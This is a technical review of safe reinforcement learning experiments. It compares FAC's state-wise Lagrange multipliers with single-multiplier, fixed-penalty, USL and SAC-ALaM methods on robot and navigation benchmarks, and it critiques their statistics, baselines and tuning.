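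## How large were the gains in the original experiments?

Ma and colleagues compared FAC with CPO, PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag on five simulated tasks. TRPO-Lag adds a single multiplier to trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO. All three baselines constrain expected cost. In three of the tasks a robot has to walk or run under a speed limit, and in the other two it steers around obstacles. They trained each method five times on each task, with different random seeds.

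FAC had the highest average return in every speed-limit task. In the obstacle tasks it had by far the fewest episodes over the limit, but also the lowest return.

### Robots with a speed limit

HalfCheetah and Walker2d are two-legged robots that move in a vertical plane, and Ant has four legs. The speed limit was 1.5 for all three. The table gives averages at the end of training, with one standard deviation across the five runs.

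| Robot | Measure | FAC | CPO | TRPO-Lag | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Return | 1318 ± 26 | 1303 ± 120 | 967 ± 56 | 1180 ± 432 |
| | Speed | 1.46 ± 0.01 | 1.41 ± 0.01 | 1.43 ± 0.13 | 1.63 ± 0.07 |
| Walker2d | Return | 1651 ± 314 | 979 ± 400 | 1483 ± 384 | 460 ± 69 |
| | Speed | 1.30 ± 0.23 | 1.32 ± 0.05 | 1.67 ± 0.20 | 1.50 ± 0.09 |
| Ant | Return | 2121 ± 68 | 1898 ± 111 | 2017 ± 119 | 1646 ± 117 |
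| | Speed | 1.48 ± 0.05 | 1.44 ± 0.05 | 1.52 ± 0.15 | 1.43 ± 0.03 |

On each robot, CPO was the best baseline that kept its average speed within the limit. FAC scored 1% higher than CPO on HalfCheetah, 69% higher on Walker2d and 12% higher on Ant. The HalfCheetah lead is negligible, since it is only 15 points and CPO's runs had a standard deviation of 120. The Walker2d lead is large, but the baselines seem to have had trouble with the task itself, and Ma and colleagues note that PPO-Lag failed to learn a meaningful policy there.

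They also point out that FAC kept both its average and most of its error bar under the limit. CPO did slightly better by this standard. Its average speed plus one standard deviation stayed below 1.5 on all three robots, while FAC's reached 1.53 on Walker2d and Ant.

Average speed is a weak test of a statewise constraint, because fast and slow stretches can offset each other. These robots also start every episode in nearly the same pose, so their initial states hardly differ. The results show that FAC can learn to move well under a constraint, but not that separate multipliers protect particular states. If every initial state is feasible, the stricter constraint itself can't explain the higher returns, because it can't raise the best achievable return.

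### Obstacles in Safety Gym

The other two tasks come from Safety Gym, a set of navigation problems in a flat arena. In Point-Button, a simple robot must press whichever button lights up while avoiding hazard zones, moving blocks and the wrong buttons. The code released by Ma and colleagues trains on the easier of this task's two constrained versions. In Car-Goal, a robot with two separately driven wheels must reach a series of target positions. Safety Gym rearranges the arena at random before each episode, so the initial states vary much more than in the speed-limit tasks.

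The limit of 10% unsafe steps is lenient compared with the usual limit in Safety Gym, which is 25 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000, or 2.5%.

Ma and colleagues call an episode dangerous if more than 10% of its steps are unsafe. They ran 100 test episodes with the final networks and counted the dangerous ones.

| Task | Measure | FAC | CPO | TRPO-Lag | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Button | Return | 17.08 ± 3.55 | 25.67 ± 1.96 | 18.76 ± 1.42 | 20.48 ± 0.63 |
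| | Unsafe steps (%) | 6.4 ± 1.8 | 13.2 ± 0.7 | 10.5 ± 5.4 | 11.1 ± 0.9 |
| | Dangerous episodes in 100 | 3 | 73 | 52 | 66 |
| Car-Goal | Return | 7.51 ± 0.56 | 18.62 ± 3.25 | 12.49 ± 1.31 | 10.99 ± 2.25 |
| | Unsafe steps (%) | 6.1 ± 2.5 | 16.7 ± 1.9 | 12.3 ± 1.6 | 9.8 ± 1.1 |
| | Dangerous episodes in 100 | 8 | 77 | 69 | 47 |

The differences in dangerous episodes are too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test episodes. Even for the closest pair, 8 against 47 on Car-Goal, the 95% intervals (roughly 4 to 15 and 37 to 57) do not overlap.

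FAC's return on Point-Button was 9% below TRPO-Lag's, 17% below PPO-Lag's and 33% below CPO's. On Car-Goal it was 32% below PPO-Lag's, 40% below TRPO-Lag's and 60% below CPO's. Ma and colleagues consider these lower returns a reasonable tradeoff for safety. The comparison with CPO means little, because CPO far exceeded the safety limit in both tasks.

The paper describes TRPO-Lag and PPO-Lag as satisfying their expectation constraints, but three of their four averages in the table exceed the 10% limit. Only PPO-Lag on Car-Goal met it, at 9.8%, which makes that the fairest of the six comparisons. In it, FAC had about a sixth as many dangerous episodes as PPO-Lag and earned about a third less reward.

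Some of these differences are uncertain because each method was run five times. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained eight methods 20 times on each of eight tasks in *CRAX*, a faster benchmark modelled partly on Safety Gym, to see how many runs a reliable comparison needs. With five runs, the 95% confidence interval extended about 22% either side of the average. FAC's return on Point-Button has an interval of about ±26%, which includes the averages of both TRPO-Lag and PPO-Lag. The loss of return on Car-Goal is much clearer.

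The counts of dangerous episodes have a similar problem, because the paper gives one number per method without the spread across runs. TRPO-Lag's unsafe rate on Point-Button had a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points, so some runs must have been well within the limit and others far above it. Another set of runs could have given a count quite different from 52.

### Would a lower average have been enough?

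If a single multiplier brings the average unsafe rate to exactly 10% and episodes vary symmetrically around that average, half of the episodes will exceed 10%. PPO-Lag's 47 dangerous episodes on Car-Goal are therefore about what its constraint allows.

A policy can meet a limit on average cost even if a few episodes far exceed it. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives the example of a policy with no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well under a limit of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times the limit.

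FAC's constraint doesn't limit the number of dangerous episodes. Suppose every step has a 10% chance of being unsafe, whatever the state. The expected discounted cost from every state is then 10, which meets the statewise constraint, but nearly half of all 1,000-step episodes will have more than 100 unsafe steps. FAC had few dangerous episodes because it stayed well below its limit, with average unsafe rates of 6.4% and 6.1%.

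On Point-Button, FAC's lower average could by itself account for most of the drop from 66 to 3 episodes in 100 above 10%. If PPO-Lag's episodes follow a bell curve around their average of 11.1%, the standard deviation has to be about 2.6 percentage points for 66 in 100 to exceed 10%. Moving that curve down to FAC's average of 6.4% without changing its shape would leave about 8 in 100 above 10%. This estimate is crude, since the real distribution may not be a bell curve and the averages come from the end of training while the counts come from separate tests.

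Ma and colleagues could have checked this by training PPO-Lag with a limit of about 6%. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lag on other tasks with limits of 15, 25 and 35, and it adapted reliably in every environment. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward by more than raising it to 35 increased it. A stricter limit would probably have given PPO-Lag far fewer dangerous episodes on Point-Button too, but also a lower return. Ma and colleagues didn't make the comparison that matters, which is whether that return would still have been higher than FAC's.

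Someone who mainly wants few dangerous episodes can also constrain the probability of such episodes directly. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does this by requiring a high quantile of the discounted cost to stay within the limit, such as the 95th percentile for a tolerated probability of 5%.

### Predicted costs across states

The paper comes closest to testing the statewise constraint with histograms from Point-Button. At several points during training, Ma and colleagues took a batch of states and plotted the distribution of v_C(s), the discounted future cost. With FAC, most states were below the limit of 10. With TRPO-Lag, the distribution was roughly symmetric with its peak near 10, so about half the states exceeded the limit. PPO-Lag's distribution was similar, and CPO had more states above the limit than either.

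These values are predictions from each method's cost critic, not measured costs. A policy can exploit its critic's underestimates of cost, so FAC's histogram may make the policy look safer than it is. One could measure the cost by restarting the simulator many times from each state and averaging the discounted cost of the runs. Ma and colleagues did something similar for the braking car, but not for this task.

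FAC's lower average also affects the histograms. In long episodes, the final unsafe rates of 6.4% for FAC and 10.5% for TRPO-Lag correspond to average values of v_C(s) of about 6.4 and 10.5. If the critics are accurate, FAC's histogram should sit about four units to the left of TRPO-Lag's, even if the two have the same shape.

Some states remained above the limit with FAC. Ma and colleagues attribute this to infeasibility, but FAC may not have learned to be safe in some of those states.

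### What a count of episodes leaves out

The test on 100 episodes uses measured costs, but it doesn't check the constraint at each visited state. Suppose a robot is unsafe for 60 consecutive steps and safe for the other 940. The episode doesn't count as dangerous because only 6% of its steps are unsafe. But at the start of the unsafe stretch, the discounted future cost is about 45, more than four times the limit. A policy that reliably behaves this way from that state violates the statewise constraint there.

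The test also doesn't establish whether the constraint holds at the initial states. The layout changes every episode, so one episode from each start can't distinguish a dangerous starting position from bad luck. Checking v_C(s) ≤ 10 would take many episodes from the same start.

The count also doesn't measure how bad the dangerous episodes were. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies agents that adapt to a new task without further training, reports an Ant task on which one method exceeded its cost budget in 18% of episodes and another in 36%. The excess averaged over all episodes was about 2.2 for both, because the first method went over by about 12 when it failed and the second by about 6. FAC's lead in dangerous episodes is much larger than twofold, so a difference in severity is unlikely to cancel it, but the benefit could be larger or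 smaller than the counts suggest.

### A different base algorithm

The most serious problem with the design is that FAC and the baselines have different base algorithms. FAC extends SAC, which learns off-policy and rewards randomness, while CPO, TRPO-Lag and PPO-Lag learn on-policy. These differences could affect return and cost whether or not the multiplier varies by state.

Tomilin and colleagues measured the effect of using SAC instead of PPO when both methods have a single multiplier. They trained SAC-Lag and PPO-Lag for 500 million steps on each of four tasks, with a cost limit of 25. SAC-Lag met the limit in all four. On Point Goal and Ant Velocity, its costs were 5.4 and 0.4, while PPO-Lag used most of the allowed cost and earned more reward. On Humanoid Height, SAC-Lag earned a reward of 4,988, compared with 2,719 for PPO-Lag.

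FAC showed the same two patterns, with low cost and low return in the obstacle tasks and high returns in the speed-limit tasks. Changing the base algorithm can therefore produce both patterns without a multiplier network. This doesn't prove that the base algorithm produced them for FAC, since the tasks and implementations differ.

Off-policy learning can also be a disadvantage. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark based on operations research problems, identifies the choice between on-policy and off-policy learning as a strong influence on constrained performance. The on-policy methods CPO and TRPO-Lag were among the most stable on this benchmark, while the off-policy method SAC-Lag was less consistent.

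Tuning adds to the uncertainty. FAC has its own learning-rate schedules, update intervals and late start for the multiplier, while Ma and colleagues adapted the baselines from public code. In one CRAX task, lowering the limit on PPO's policy change per update from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPO-Lag's reward from at most 34 to about 81. Ma and colleagues set this limit to 0.2. Their learning curves also use training iterations instead of environment steps, which makes it hard to compare how much experience each method needed.

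SAC-Lag would have been a better baseline, because it shares FAC's base algorithm but has a single multiplier. With the same training schedule and late start, any remaining difference would have come from the multiplier network.

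## Do the gains remain when the methods share a base algorithm?

*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared FAC with a method that uses a single multiplier, with both built on TD3. Unlike SAC, TD3 has a deterministic policy and explores by adding noise to its actions. Both methods used the same learning rates, discount factors and batch size, and both averaged their constraint over states from the replay buffer. FAC had the lower average test cost in five of six tasks and the lower return in four. Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

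### Six tasks on TD3

In SpeedLimit, a four-legged robot runs along an avenue and must stay below 1.5 m/s. In Stabilization, a cart balances a pole whose angle and angular velocity must stay small. In PathTracking, a quadrotor follows a circular path and must stay within a rectangular area. In SafetyGym, a point robot drives to a goal past eight hazards. In PandaPush, a robot arm pushes a cube to a target without hitting a second cube, and in SafeDriving, a car must avoid collisions and stay on the road. Each unsafe step has a cost of 1.

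The table gives averages over five runs with 95% confidence intervals. The test cost rate is the percentage of unsafe steps with the final policy, and the training cost rate is the percentage over all of training.

| Task | Return, single | Return, FAC | Test cost (%), single | Test cost (%), FAC | Training cost (%), single | Training cost (%), FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeedLimit | 897.32 ± 77.80 | 978.77 ± 12.12 | 27.17 ± 14.00 | 1.07 ± 0.58 | 8.01 ± 3.28 | 1.85 ± 0.40 |
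| Stabilization | 231.61 ± 2.12 | 214.20 ± 19.38 | 0.03 ± 0.06 | 0.02 ± 0.03 | 9.05 ± 0.85 | 2.07 ± 0.19 |
| PathTracking | 240.50 ± 2.03 | 218.28 ± 28.99 | 5.77 ± 2.27 | 6.33 ± 3.55 | 12.18 ± 2.10 | 11.92 ± 2.43 |
| SafetyGym | 12.28 ± 0.87 | 9.66 ± 1.24 | 2.47 ± 0.41 | 1.84 ± 0.88 | 4.31 ± 0.27 | 3.97 ± 0.42 |
| PandaPush | 0.77 ± 0.35 | 0.92 ± 0.08 | 6.28 ± 4.44 | 3.48 ± 2.55 | 10.37 ± 2.52 | 4.28 ± 2.84 |
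| SafeDriving | 0.74 ± 0.05 | 0.69 ± 0.04 | 1.85 ± 0.98 | 0.66 ± 0.10 | 2.33 ± 0.44 | 1.30 ± 0.13 |

If the two intervals in a pair have half-widths h₁ and h₂, the interval for the difference between the averages has a half-width of roughly √(h₁² + h₂²). By this standard, FAC's test cost was clearly lower only in SpeedLimit and SafeDriving. The PandaPush figures may contain a copying error, because the single multiplier's test cost rate and interval are identical to those of another method in the same row.

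The evidence is stronger for training. FAC's training cost rate was lower in all six tasks, and the difference exceeded the noise in all but PathTracking and SafetyGym.

FAC's return was clearly worse only in SafetyGym, where it was 21% lower than the single multiplier's. Its 9% gain in SpeedLimit is borderline, and the other returns are too close to tell which method did better. With a shared base algorithm, FAC therefore keeps some advantage in cost, but its gains are much less consistent than in the original obstacle tasks.

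### What a limit of 0.1 requires

Zhang and colleagues set the cost limit to 0.1 in every task, compared with 10 in FAC's original obstacle tasks. In a task without randomness, an unsafe step after t steps adds 0.99ᵗ to the discounted cost. This exceeds 0.1 for every t up to 229, so a policy that meets the limit has no unsafe step in the next 229 steps. With randomness, the limit allows, for example, a 10% chance of a single unsafe step right away.

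By the conversion described earlier, a limit of 0.1 allows about one unsafe step in a thousand. Both methods met this limit in Stabilization. In the other five tasks, FAC's test cost rates were about 7 to 63 times the allowed rate, and the single-multiplier method's were about 18 to 270 times.

Such a low limit also removes most of the difference between the two constraints. Costs are never negative, so if the average future cost is at most 0.1, at most 10% of states can have a future cost of 1 or more, and at most 1% can have one of 10 or more. A single-multiplier policy that met its constraint would therefore have little slack in some states to offset excess in others. So the experiment mainly compares how well two training methods approach nearly the same goal, and it can't show whether separate multipliers prevent high costs in states where an average constraint would allow them.

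In the appendix, Zhang and colleagues argue that constraints on the average are unsuitable for limits near zero. They trained CPO, PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag on Stabilization with a limit of exactly zero, and the policies failed to improve and still incurred costs. But on the same task, TD3 with a single multiplier had only 0.03% unsafe steps and a higher average return than FAC. The failures may therefore have come from the on-policy learners or the limit of exactly zero, rather than from constraining the average.

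### Different starting penalties

Besides the multiplier network, the two TD3 versions differ in their starting multipliers. The single multiplier starts at 0. FAC's multiplier is a softplus output, which starts at about 0.69 in every state if the raw output is near zero, as it usually is. Both multipliers have a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, so an excess cost of 10 raises the single multiplier by 0.0001 per update. It would take about 6,900 such updates to reach 0.69.

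FAC therefore penalises cost from the first policy update, while the single multiplier does so only after a delay. This could explain the result in Stabilization, where both final policies were almost perfectly safe but the single multiplier had a much higher cost rate during training, with about 7,000 more unsafe steps over 100,000 steps. Starting the single multiplier at 0.69 would have tested this explanation.

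The SpeedLimit result is harder to explain. The final policy trained with a single multiplier was unsafe in 27.17% of steps, but only 8.01% of training steps were unsafe, so the policy seems to have become less safe late in training. Zhang and colleagues attribute swings in the learning curves to an oscillating multiplier, but under their printed update the multiplier can hardly fall. True costs are never negative, so the slack is at most 0.1, and one update lowers the multiplier by at most 10⁻⁶. 500,000 updates would therefore lower it by at most 0.5. A larger drop would require a cost critic that predicts negative costs, or an optimiser that rescales the gradients.

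FAC has the same asymmetry, because each state's excess can approach 100 but its slack can't exceed 0.1. With a limit this low, dual ascent mostly raises the penalty until it is large enough.

### Sensitivity to the multiplier's learning rate

Zhang and colleagues also varied the multiplier's learning rate. Performance could drop sharply at higher rates, and they say this was especially pronounced in FAC. But their plots show the single multiplier on a car with a speed limit and FAC on the driving simulator, so the tasks alone could explain the difference in sensitivity. The earlier *SafeRL-Kit* paper by Zhang and colleagues draws the same conclusion about FAC from the same two tasks.

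Both papers recommend a multiplier learning rate far below the policy's. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues also aimed to remove FAC's instability with SAC-ALaM, which uses SAC as its base algorithm.

The earlier *SafeRL-Kit* paper also compares final performance on the car task. With the same speed limit of 1.5 m/s, FAC had 7.83 ± 5.23 unsafe steps per episode and the single multiplier had 7.28 ± 3.11. Episodes last up to 500 steps, so both rates are about 1.5%. FAC's average reward was 12% higher, but this is within the noise. The gap of 26 percentage points on the four-legged robot did not appear on a car with the same settings for the multiplier.

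The paper's second task is the driving simulator, where FAC had 3.29 ± 0.50 unsafe steps per episode and the single-multiplier method had 9.23 ± 4.88. Dividing these figures by 500 and rounding gives the SafeDriving test cost rates in the table. The two papers probably report the same runs, so they don't provide independent evidence for FAC's advantage in driving.

### How far does a baseline depend on tuning?

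*SafeRL-Kit* uses the same starting value and learning rate for the single multiplier in all six tasks. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, examined how much such choices matter. They trained PPO on four navigation tasks and four speed-limit tasks, with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10. Each setting had ten runs of 35 million steps. They used the results to plot the best return at each level of cost and to pick a fixed multiplier for each cost limit.

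The best multiplier varied widely between tasks, and between cost limits within a task, even after the gradients were rescaled so that reward and cost had equal influence at a multiplier of 1 in every task.

They then compared the chosen fixed multiplier with two rules that adjust the multiplier during training, ordinary dual ascent and a PID controller. Dual ascent responds to the accumulated excess over the limit, and the PID controller also responds to the current excess. With two limits per task, there were 16 comparisons. Among the methods that met the limit, dual ascent had the best return in seven comparisons, the PID controller in six and the fixed multiplier in two. No method met the limit in the remaining one.

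The ranking often changed with the limit. In the Point Goal task with a limit of 10 unsafe steps per episode, dual ascent met the limit with 9.06 unsafe steps and earned a return of 6.62. The PID controller earned a return of 22.34 but took 27.47 unsafe steps. When the limit was 25, both methods slightly exceeded it, with similar returns of 22.83 and 24.73. In the Point Push task, dual ascent was the only method within the limit of 10, and the PID controller was the only one within the limit of 25.

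In both FAC's original experiments and *SafeRL-Kit*, the result of comparing FAC with one tuning of dual ascent at one cost limit could therefore depend on the choice of baseline. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing several limits, including some where a small reduction in cost greatly lowers return and some where it barely does. Their main results use PPO, and preliminary runs with SAC gave different trade-offs between return and cost, so we can't simply reuse their best multipliers with TD3.

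### The opposite result on TRPO

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compared FAC with a single-multiplier method, both built on TRPO, in 45 tasks that combine different robots, goals and hazards. FAC had a higher return in 36 tasks, a higher final cost in 32, and both in 26. In *SafeRL-Kit*, by contrast, FAC tended to be safer but have a lower return.

The pattern resembles the effect of a weaker penalty, which the settings could have caused. Zhao and colleagues set the cost limit to zero. Because costs are never negative, the true excess is never negative either, so it never pushes either multiplier down. The penalty therefore depends on how quickly each multiplier grows. The learning rate was 0.005 for the single multiplier but 0.0001 for FAC's multiplier network. These rates act on different quantities, so FAC's penalty did not necessarily grow 50 times more slowly, but the comparison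 doesn't control for how fast the penalty grows.

Another problem is that the printed objective for FAC multiplies λ(s) by the excess of the average cost, not by the excess in state s. That excess is the same for every state, so it factors out of the average, and the mean of λ(s) acts as a single multiplier. If the code follows this equation, the experiment doesn't test separate multipliers for each state.

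Zhao and colleagues ran each method only twice per task and report no intervals. Differences on individual tasks are therefore unreliable, although a pattern across 45 tasks is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Their experiments and the Minitaur comparison by Bohez and colleagues, which used MPO, together show no consistent effect of a multiplier network across base algorithms.

### Would a fixed penalty be enough?

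If dual ascent mostly searches for a large enough penalty, one could choose a large penalty at the start and leave it there. Zhang and colleagues tried this in both *SafeRL-Kit* papers. They replaced the multiplier network with a constant κ and penalised only the cost above the limit:

J_π = E[−Q(s, a) + κ max(0, Q_C(s, a) − d)].

A theorem on exact penalties justifies the change. If κ is at least as large as the largest optimal multiplier, the best policy under the constraints also minimises the penalised loss. The proof takes two steps. Let π* be the best policy that meets the limit in every state, and let λ*(s) be the optimal multipliers. If strong duality holds, then for any policy π with future costs v_C(s),

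−J(π*) ≤ −J(π) + E[λ*(s) (v_C(s) − d)] ≤ −J(π) + κ E[max(0, v_C(s) − d)].

The first inequality holds because π* minimises the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers. The second holds because replacing a negative excess with zero, or λ*(s) with a larger κ, cannot lower the right-hand side. The last expression is the penalised loss of π. Since π* has no excess, its penalised loss is −J(π*), so no policy can have a lower penalised loss than π*.

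The largest optimal multiplier for states A and B is 10, so a penalty of 10 on the excess was enough earlier. With κ = 5, the agent in A gains from raising x until 20 − x = 5, so it stops at x = 15.

| Penalty κ on cost above 10 | Cost in A | Cost in B | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 10 | 134 |
| 5 | 15 | 10 | 128.75 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 110 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 110 |

Raising κ above 10 changes nothing, but an ordinary multiplier of 100 would also penalise the first ten units of cost, so the agent would choose x = 0 in both states and earn nothing. Spoor and colleagues applied their fixed multipliers to all costs, so the poor results of those multipliers aren't evidence against penalising only the excess.

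The earlier *SafeRL-Kit* paper slightly overstates the theorem by saying that the two problems have exactly the same solutions when κ equals the largest multiplier. Suppose the reward and the cost are both x and the limit is 10, so the optimal multiplier is 1. With κ = 1, each extra unit above 10 adds as much penalty as reward, so every x above 10 is as good as x = 10. A slightly larger κ removes the tie. The tie doesn't arise in state A because the reward for each extra unit keeps falling.

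### Where a fixed penalty can fail

The largest multiplier isn't known in advance, depends on the scale of the reward, and may be infinite. Suppose a state has an unavoidable cost of 12, and the agent can incur x more cost to earn a reward of 20x − x²/2. With a fixed penalty of κ = 5, the agent adds 15, for a total cost of 27. It adds nothing only if κ is at least 20. FAC's multiplier would keep growing until the agent stopped adding cost. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed penalty gives only an approximate solution in such states. However, a growing multiplier output by a network can spread from an infeasible state to its neighbours, and a fixed penalty avoids this.

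The theorem also relies on strong duality, which is not guaranteed for statewise constraints. Like FAC's loss, this loss uses the cost from each visited state, so it has the same flaw at the junction described earlier, even with a very large κ.

When the critic underestimates the cost and predicts a value below the limit, the fixed penalty becomes zero, but an ordinary multiplier above zero still pushes the policy to reduce the cost.

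### Tests of the fixed penalty

The earlier *SafeRL-Kit* paper calls the method exact penalty optimization and sets κ to 5. In the car task, the method's reward was 684.86 ± 3.19, compared with 631.55 ± 34.92 for FAC. Its training cost rate was 2%, compared with 7% for FAC, but the final costs were too noisy to show a difference. In the driving simulator, the method had slightly more unsafe steps per episode than FAC (4.29 ± 0.71 against 3.29 ± 0.50). Its success rate was higher (73% against 68%), but within the noise.

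In the later paper, Zhang and colleagues made the fixed penalty the first stage of Unrolling Safety Layer (USL). The second stage corrects actions before the agent takes them. If the cost critic predicts a cost above the limit, USL adjusts the action in small steps that lower the prediction. Each step changes the most affected part of the action by 0.05, and USL takes at most 20 steps, enough to reduce a full-strength command from 1 to 0.

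They also trained the first stage alone on two tasks. These runs allow a nearly direct comparison between one constant penalty and FAC's multiplier network. The table also includes the earlier results for the single multiplier and FAC.

| Method | SpeedLimit return | SpeedLimit test cost (%) | PathTracking return | PathTracking test cost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single multiplier | 897.32 ± 77.80 | 27.17 ± 14.00 | 240.50 ± 2.03 | 5.77 ± 2.27 |
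| FAC | 978.77 ± 12.12 | 1.07 ± 0.58 | 218.28 ± 28.99 | 6.33 ± 3.55 |
| Fixed penalty only | 1016.03 ± 29.17 | 5.05 ± 2.69 | 242.32 ± 0.27 | 0.49 ± 0.09 |
| Fixed penalty and correction (USL) | 965.97 ± 5.09 | 0.63 ± 0.55 | 241.74 ± 0.80 | 0.09 ± 0.09 |

The PathTracking cost rates in the last two rows are probably on a different scale from those in the main results. Unconstrained TD3 has a test cost rate of 48.40% in the main results but 24.20%, exactly half, in the ablation. For USL, the figures are 0.17% and 0.09%. The training cost rates agree, so the difference seems to come from how the test rate was calculated. Doubling the fixed penalty's rate gives about 1%, still well below FAC's 6.33%.

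In SpeedLimit, FAC's cost rate was about four percentage points lower than the fixed penalty's, which exceeds the noise, but FAC earned slightly less reward. Each method therefore did better on one of the two tasks. Replacing the single multiplier with the fixed penalty in SpeedLimit lowered the test cost rate from 27.17% to 5.05%, about 85% of the improvement that FAC achieved. The fixed penalty is the same in every state, so most of FAC's largest gain in *SafeRL-Kit* doesn't require a penalty that varies by state.

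Ignoring costs below the limit can't change the goal much here, because the limit is only 0.1. It may still help training by keeping small critic errors in safe states from influencing the policy. The other differences are that the penalty starts at 5 and never changes. Zhang and colleagues don't separate these effects.

The κ experiments on SpeedLimit used values of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 with both stages of USL. The learning curves were almost identical once κ was large enough, while a small κ could leave the constraint unenforced. But the second stage may have hidden differences between the penalties. The earlier paper found the same pattern for the fixed penalty alone and recommends searching for the best value above 5. The method therefore still needs some tuning, although the same κ worked across tasks whose returns range from below 1 to about 1,000.

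Another of their experiments seems to suggest the opposite. On Stabilization, they subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe step, and they say the balance between reward and safety was difficult to tune. With a limit of 0.1, this objective is almost the same as the exact penalty. The main practical difference is that one critic has to learn reward and penalty together, so the difficulty may come from learning the values rather than from using a fixed weight.

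The correction stage brought USL's average test cost rate below FAC's in every task except SafeDriving. The difference is clear in PathTracking and PandaPush. The correction increases the time per decision from 0.5 to 2.5 milliseconds. It can also greatly reduce reward. In the conference version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues report a return of 6.36 for USL in SafetyGym, about a third less than FAC's and half the single multiplier's.

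## What changes when the multiplier network is fitted to a target?

A fixed penalty can't oscillate, but someone has to choose its size. SAC-ALaM, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues proposed in 2026, keeps FAC's multiplier network and makes two changes intended to stabilise its training. It adds a quadratic penalty on excess cost to the policy's loss, and trains the multiplier network by regression towards a target instead of by gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues compared it with seven other methods, including FAC and a method with a single multiplier. Five of the seven use SAC.

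Both changes come from augmented Lagrangian methods. Hestenes and Powell introduced these methods in the 1960s for equality constraints, and Rockafellar extended them to inequalities such as a cost limit (Deng, Wang and colleagues, *The Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, 2025).

### A weight that reacts before the multiplier does

Write F(s) = v_C(s) − d for the excess in state s, which is negative if there is slack. FAC's penalty in that state is λF. SAC-ALaM replaces it with

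λF + ½ρF²  if λ + ρF > 0,  and −λ²/(2ρ) otherwise,

where ρ is a positive number called the penalty factor. The second expression doesn't depend on F, so a state far enough below the limit puts no pressure on the policy. The derivative with respect to F is the weight that the policy puts on one more unit of cost:

max(0, λ + ρF).

In FAC, this weight is λ regardless of the current excess. In SAC-ALaM, it changes as soon as the predicted cost changes, even before the multiplier network updates. With λ = 0.5 and ρ = 1, an excess of 4 raises the weight to 4.5, and a slack of 0.5 or more lowers it to zero.

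Others had used similar corrections for a single multiplier. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) introduced the PID controller mentioned earlier. The term ρF in SAC-ALaM's weight acts much like the part of that controller that responds to the current excess. APPO, by Dai, Ji and colleagues, adds a quadratic term to PPO with a single multiplier.

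Squaring the excess makes noise more harmful. If single-action estimates of the excess have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2, their squares average 4, and the policy is penalized for a violation that doesn't exist. Averaging five estimates before squaring reduces this penalty term to 0.8. SAC-ALaM samples five actions per state and averages their predicted costs, whereas FAC uses one action.

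### Repeated updates in state A

State A shows what the quadratic term does to the multiplier. The reward there is 20x − x²/2, the cost is x, and the limit is 10, so the correct multiplier is 10. Under plain dual ascent with step size η, the agent picks x = 20 − λ and the excess is 10 − λ. The update is

λ ← λ + η(10 − λ),

which multiplies the multiplier's error, λ − 10, by 1 − η. Between η = 1 and η = 2 the multiplier overshoots but still converges. Above 2 the error grows at every update, until the floor at zero turns the growth into an endless cycle.

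With the quadratic term, the agent stops where the marginal reward equals the new weight:

20 − x = λ + ρ(x − 10), so x − 10 = (10 − λ)/(1 + ρ).

The multiplier then moves by ρ times this excess, which divides its error, λ − 10, by 1 + ρ. For every positive ρ, the error shrinks but keeps its sign, so the multiplier never overshoots. The table shows the cost in A when the multiplier starts at zero and the agent finds its best action before each update.

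| Round | Plain, η = 0.5 | Plain, η = 5 | Augmented, ρ = 0.5 | Augmented, ρ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 16.67 | 11.67 |
| 2 | 15 | 0 | 14.44 | 10.28 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 20 | 12.96 | 10.05 |
| 4 | 11.25 | 0 | 11.98 | 10.01 |

At a step size of 0.5, plain dual ascent is ahead by the third round. The augmented method's advantage is that it can safely take large steps.

It can do so because its policy already responds to the next multiplier. The multiplier then moves to the weight the policy used, λ + ρF, so the excess is 10 − λ_new and the update is λ_new = λ + ρ(10 − λ_new). This is called a proximal point step in optimisation theory. *An Interior Point-Proximal Method of Multipliers for Convex Quadratic Programming* (2019) describes the equivalence between an augmented Lagrangian method on the original problem and a proximal point method on the multipliers as well known. Deng and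 colleagues note that this view relies on ordinary strong duality, and therefore on convexity.

The quadratic term helps even more when the reward is linear. Suppose a state offers a reward of 5x for any x from 0 to 20. With a plain multiplier below 5 the agent picks 20, and above 5 it picks 0. At exactly 5 every x scores the same, so no multiplier makes x = 10 the single best choice, and dual ascent swings between 0 and 20. With the quadratic term and ρ = 1, the agent picks the x that satisfies 5 = λ + (x − 10). Starting from λ = 0, it picks 15, the multiplier moves to 5, and the agent then picks 10 and stays there.

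These calculations let the agent find its best action before every multiplier update. SAC-ALaM approximates this by updating the multiplier network only once every 200 policy steps. Each update takes five regression steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, while the policy learns at 10⁻⁴. Counting both the number of steps and the learning rates, the policy therefore moves about 400 times as fast as the multiplier network, compared with 1.8 times at the start of FAC's original schedule.

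### Is the regression different from gradient ascent?

For each sampled state, SAC-ALaM computes the target

λ_target(s) = max(λ(s) + ρF(s), 0).

The target λ_target(s) is the value that dual ascent with step size ρ would store if every state had its own table entry. Training then adjusts the network's weights w to minimise the average of (λ_w(s) − λ_target(s))² over a batch from the replay buffer. Zhang and colleagues expect fitting to a target to prevent the errors that arise when an update in one state changes the multipliers of its neighbours.

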